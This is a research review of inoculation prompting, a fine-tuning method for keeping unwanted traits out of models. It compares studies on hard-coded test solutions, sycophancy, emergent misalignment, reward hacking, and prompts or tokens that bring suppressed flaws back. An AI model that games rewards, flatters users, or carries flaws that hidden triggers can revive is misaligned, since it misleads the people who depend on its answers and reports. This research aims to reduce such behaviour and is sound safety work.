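With suitable wording, the added request reduced the flaw in all four cases and mostly preserved the skill. In the coding task, training with two of the four requests left the model solving more new problems correctly than before, even though every training solution was hard-coded. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned valid Python from those solutions. On the reviews, the best request recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Warning the model against the flaw only at test time helped less.

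Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. In one run, every training prompt included "You always respond in Spanish." With a different prompt at test time, Qwen2.5-7B answered in English in capital letters 75 percent of the time. When the training prompt described the capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 96 percent of the time. A model trained without either prompt almost never gave either kind of answer, and no training example contained one. The first result depended on the test prompt, though, and fell to 35 percent when that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" without a request to be concise.

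The same team also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model express harmful views on unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated these views in GPT-4.1. The model still wrote insecure code under ordinary prompts, perhaps because the added prompt described malice rather than faulty code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment in three other models from about 7 percent of answers to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

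### How much of the flaw remains

The method works much better on some flaws than on others. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) compared six flaws. In each case, 95 percent of the training outputs had the flaw and all had a desired trait, such as answering in French. The table shows how strongly the models displayed each flaw, from 0 to 100, when given an ordinary prompt at test time.

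| Flaw | Before fine-tuning | Trained without the request | Trained with the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing in capitals | 4.9 | 83.0 | 11.5 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 67.4 | 16.4 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 16.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 94.7 | 73.3 |
| Harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 |

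Rewriting the instruction to request the flawed output prevented 92 percent of the increase in capitals but only 16 percent of the increase in harmful financial advice.

### Does the request have to describe the flaw?

Changing the prompt between training and test does not seem to be enough by itself. Wichers and colleagues tried several unrelated requests, including "Do not write any code in C#" for the coding task and a claim about shoe size for the restaurant reviews. These did much worse than requests that described the flaw. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled one of their effective prompts but left out its mention of subtle errors in the code. It did not prevent emergent misalignment.

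Another of their experiments kept the prompt's wording the same but varied what the model had already learned about it. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers under "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish under "You are Bob", so the German had not spread. When they skipped the first stage, the German spread beyond the "You are Alice" prompt. This is good evidence that inoculation can depend on what a prompt means to the model.

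But the relevant meaning can be crude. Tan and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Another copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favorite animal 25 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. Adding a prompt about loving owls during training prevented the increase, as did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude toward owls.

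Small changes in wording can also have large effects. "You are malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but "You are evil" was much less effective. In the sycophancy task, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the request far less effective.

### The fixed prompt as a cue

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), attribute part of the effect to the repeated use of one prompt. Training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt, which they call conditionalization. This affects desired traits as well as flaws, so when the prompt is missing, a flaw may fade partly because everything the model learned fades.

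Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. The added requests described only the flaws, but the desired trait also weakened in five of the six tasks, by 2 to 16 points. These drops are small compared with the 72-point drop in capitals. In the financial task, the flaw fell by 13 points and the desired trait by only 2. A general weakening can therefore explain only part of the effect in these tasks, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

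Riché and Warncke varied the wording of the request from example to example to weaken the link to one exact prompt. This could restore the desired trait, but it often brought back much of the flaw too. Across seven experimental setups, they could not determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalization, and the amount seems to vary greatly between setups.

One result suggests that conditionalization isn't the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the prompt worked only as a cue for the flaw, restoring it should have removed all of the protection.

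### Prompts that bring the flaw back

Inoculated models can show the flaw again under prompts that don't request it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, and found that the prompt "You write secure code" elicited some emergent misalignment from it. The training prompt didn't mention insecure code, and the test prompt asked for secure code.

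*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such triggers in three setups where inoculation was known to leave them. Misaligned answers returned under direct denials (such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), prompts with a similar structure (such as "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant") and harmless remarks about good and evil. Prompts about unrelated subjects, such as astronomy, served as the baseline. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern with capitals. The inoculated model scored 11.5 under the ordinary test prompt but averaged 31.1 across several kinds of prompt that didn't ask for capitals.

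These models respond to a change of instruction, so they pass the sensitivity test. But a model that behaves the same way under "You are malicious" and "You are not malicious" is not doing what it was told. Its behavior seems to depend on the prompt's topic, vocabulary and form rather than its full meaning. Unrelated prompts make poor inoculations, so the models are not just responding to the presence of added text.

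### What a strong request leaves to learn

Wichers and colleagues found that a request usually works better if it already elicits the flaw strongly before training. Across the prompts they tried, the correlation between the two was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and a version of the coding task with the model Mixtral. They propose a simple model of why:

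change in the flaw without the request = k × (flaw in the training outputs − flaw that the request elicits before training).

Here k is the share of training's effect on behavior under the request that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose every training solution is hard-coded, the untrained model never hard-codes unless asked, and k is 1. If the request makes the untrained model hard-code 80 percent of the time, training adds only 20 points of hard-coding under ordinary prompts. If the request works 30 percent of the time, training adds 70 points. If the request elicits more of the flaw than the training outputs contain, training should make the model show less of the flaw under ordinary prompts than it did at the start.

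In a test with writing styles such as brevity and playfulness, k was consistently close to 1. The same test showed that inoculation can block a desired trait. When the training responses were empathetic and playful, requesting playfulness kept the model from learning either trait. Playful responses already tend to be empathetic, so the request left the model little empathy to learn.

A k of 1 means that training changes the model's behavior by the same amount with and without the request. In that case, training has not taught the model to show the flaw only when asked. The model could already do so, and the request made the flawed output likely before training began. Fine-tuning has little effect on an output that is already likely. If the request raises an output's probability from 1 to 90 percent, its training loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) falls from 4.6 to 0.1.

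In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers team wrote that the original theory was about making the instructions match the reinforced behavior, but had since concluded that the method works for a different reason. The request elicits worse behavior than the recorded outputs show, so training on those outputs does not strengthen that behavior. If so, inoculation works because the model already follows instructions, and its success is weak evidence that relabeled pairs teach instruction following.

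This may explain the differences between flaws. An instruction-tuned model readily writes in capitals when asked but may resist giving dangerous medical advice. However, none of the coding requests made the Qwen-2 base model hard-code before training, and they still reduced hard-coding after training. So a request does not always have to elicit a flaw before training in order to reduce it afterward.

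### Replacing the request with an adapter

Riché and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. They first trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the flaw. They then attached it to the model and froze it while they trained a second adapter on data containing both the flaw and the desired trait. For deployment, they kept only the second adapter.

Adapters worked even for flaws that a prompt could not elicit. In one experiment, the training answers were French text encoded with a cipher that the original model could not use on request. An inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but with the first adapter attached, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write when asked.

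A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait did much worse than one trained on the flaw. In the three setups where prompts had left new triggers, the simplest adapter produced none. But it kept less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting, and the average differences across nine setups were uncertain. Still, if removable weights can replace the request, the effect doesn't require a written instruction.

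### Showing the model what to do without the request

Stratified inoculation addresses what the formula leaves undefined. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the 5 percent of outputs that had the desired trait without the flaw until they made up a quarter of the training data. They paired these clean outputs with various prompts that didn't request the flaw, including denials of it, and kept the request in the prompts for the flawed outputs.

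Across the six tasks, the flaw's average strength under an ordinary prompt was 17, compared with 47 for standard inoculation and 14 before fine-tuning. Harmful financial advice fell from 76.7 to 17.4. The desired trait was stronger in five tasks but weaker in the financial one. Repeating the same clean outputs under the inoculation prompt helped less, so pairing them with other prompts mattered.

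The method also reduces the damage from negated prompts, because the training data now include examples of how to respond to them. When sorting errors left flawed outputs under ordinary prompts, much of the flaw returned. Clean outputs left under the inoculation prompt did little harm, but they weakened the flaw when users requested it, roughly in proportion to the share of clean outputs, as the imitation formula would predict.

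*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the hard-coding experiment with newer models of about 30 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which each model hard-coded the answer.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, no inoculation | Ordinary prompt, stratified inoculation | Asked to hard-code, before fine-tuning | Asked to hard-code, stratified inoculation |
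| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 31.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 40.1 | 80.9 |

Qwen and OLMo became about twice as likely to hard-code when asked, but seldom did so otherwise. This is consistent with having learned to hard-code on request, and the test requests included paraphrases. Gemma already complied almost every time, so it had little to learn. However, the clean examples taught the models what to do without the request, so the result does not show that relabeling flawed outputs alone would have the same effect.

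### A request that users cannot type

Teaching a model to produce the flaw on request is a problem if users can make that request. Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new token, which they taught the model from about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the flaw. They inoculated the model with that token, then removed the token from the deployed model.

In most tests on harmful advice and unpopular tastes, the original English request produced misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time after stratified inoculation, but at most 8 percent of the time after inoculation with the token. For Qwen trained on dangerous sports advice, the token reduced the rate from 32 to 0.1 percent. But token inoculation also weakened the desired trait in OLMo, where it appeared in 15 to 49 percent of answers, compared with about 50 percent after stratified inoculation.

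The model still had the flaw after the token was removed, and the flaw returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back. They also tried a token that started as a copy of the word "thing" and was not trained to have a new meaning. Without any label at test time, the resulting models gave advice with an average danger score of 0.152 out of 1, compared with 0.129 for the trained token and 0.126 for the English request with the same clean examples. On Qwen and Gemma, however, typing "thing" could bring the flaw back.

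An almost arbitrary token therefore kept the flaw out of ordinary answers nearly as well as a request did, although meaningless prompts had failed for Tan and colleagues. The clean examples may explain the difference. They made up half of this training data and never included the token, so the token alone distinguished flawed outputs from clean ones. Without such examples, the model has to rely on what it has already learned about the prompt's meaning.

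The token barely reduced sycophancy. With it, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent after stratified inoculation and 29.8 percent with no inoculation. Even when inoculation reduces agreement, it rarely leads models to reject the false claim and give the right answer, according to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026).

### Use in reinforcement learning

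Companies have used inoculation in production. In a 2025 Anthropic study cited by Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Africa and Holmes describe Anthropic risk reports that record the use of inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

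The 75 to 90 percent figure covers broader misbehavior caused by the hacking, and inoculation may do less to prevent the hacking itself. Africa and Holmes report that Wong, Engels and Nanda found in 2026 that it gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that the model writes its own outputs during this training, so a prompt that invites hacking may lead it to try more hacks and receive rewards for them.

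The kind of request that works also seems to depend on the training method. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general requests worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed requests that described the particular flaw. This is possibly because a model in reinforcement learning produces its own outputs, so the hack it uses already fits its reading of a general request. The recorded outputs used in supervised fine-tuning may contain a hack that the same request would not have elicited.

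In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and is then trained on that answer paired with a prompt that permits misbehavior. This avoids encouraging hacks during generation, but any hack that still occurs becomes an example of permitted behavior.

### Describing the evaluator instead of the flaw

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training output with a description of the person or program that judged it. After training, they ask the model to satisfy a better evaluator than any in the data. In one experiment, every training article had a progressive or conservative slant, and the label named that slant. When they then asked for "UNBIASED" articles, 64.8 percent of the model's responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without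 labels. Shuffling the labels reduced the figure to 49.4 percent, so the improvement depended on the labels matching the articles. The original model scored 82.0 percent, which means the labels prevented only about half of the damage from the slanted data.

In the second experiment, a model judged users' answers to addition problems, and the label gave the evaluator's suggestibility. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward equal to the suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, while correcting the user earned 1. With the label set to zero at test time, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent without labels. Three of the nine training runs kept the original model's sycophancy. In the other six, the model responded sensibly to a label outside its training range, but it did not have to reverse what it had learned,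 because correcting the user already earned more than agreeing whenever the suggestibility was below 1.
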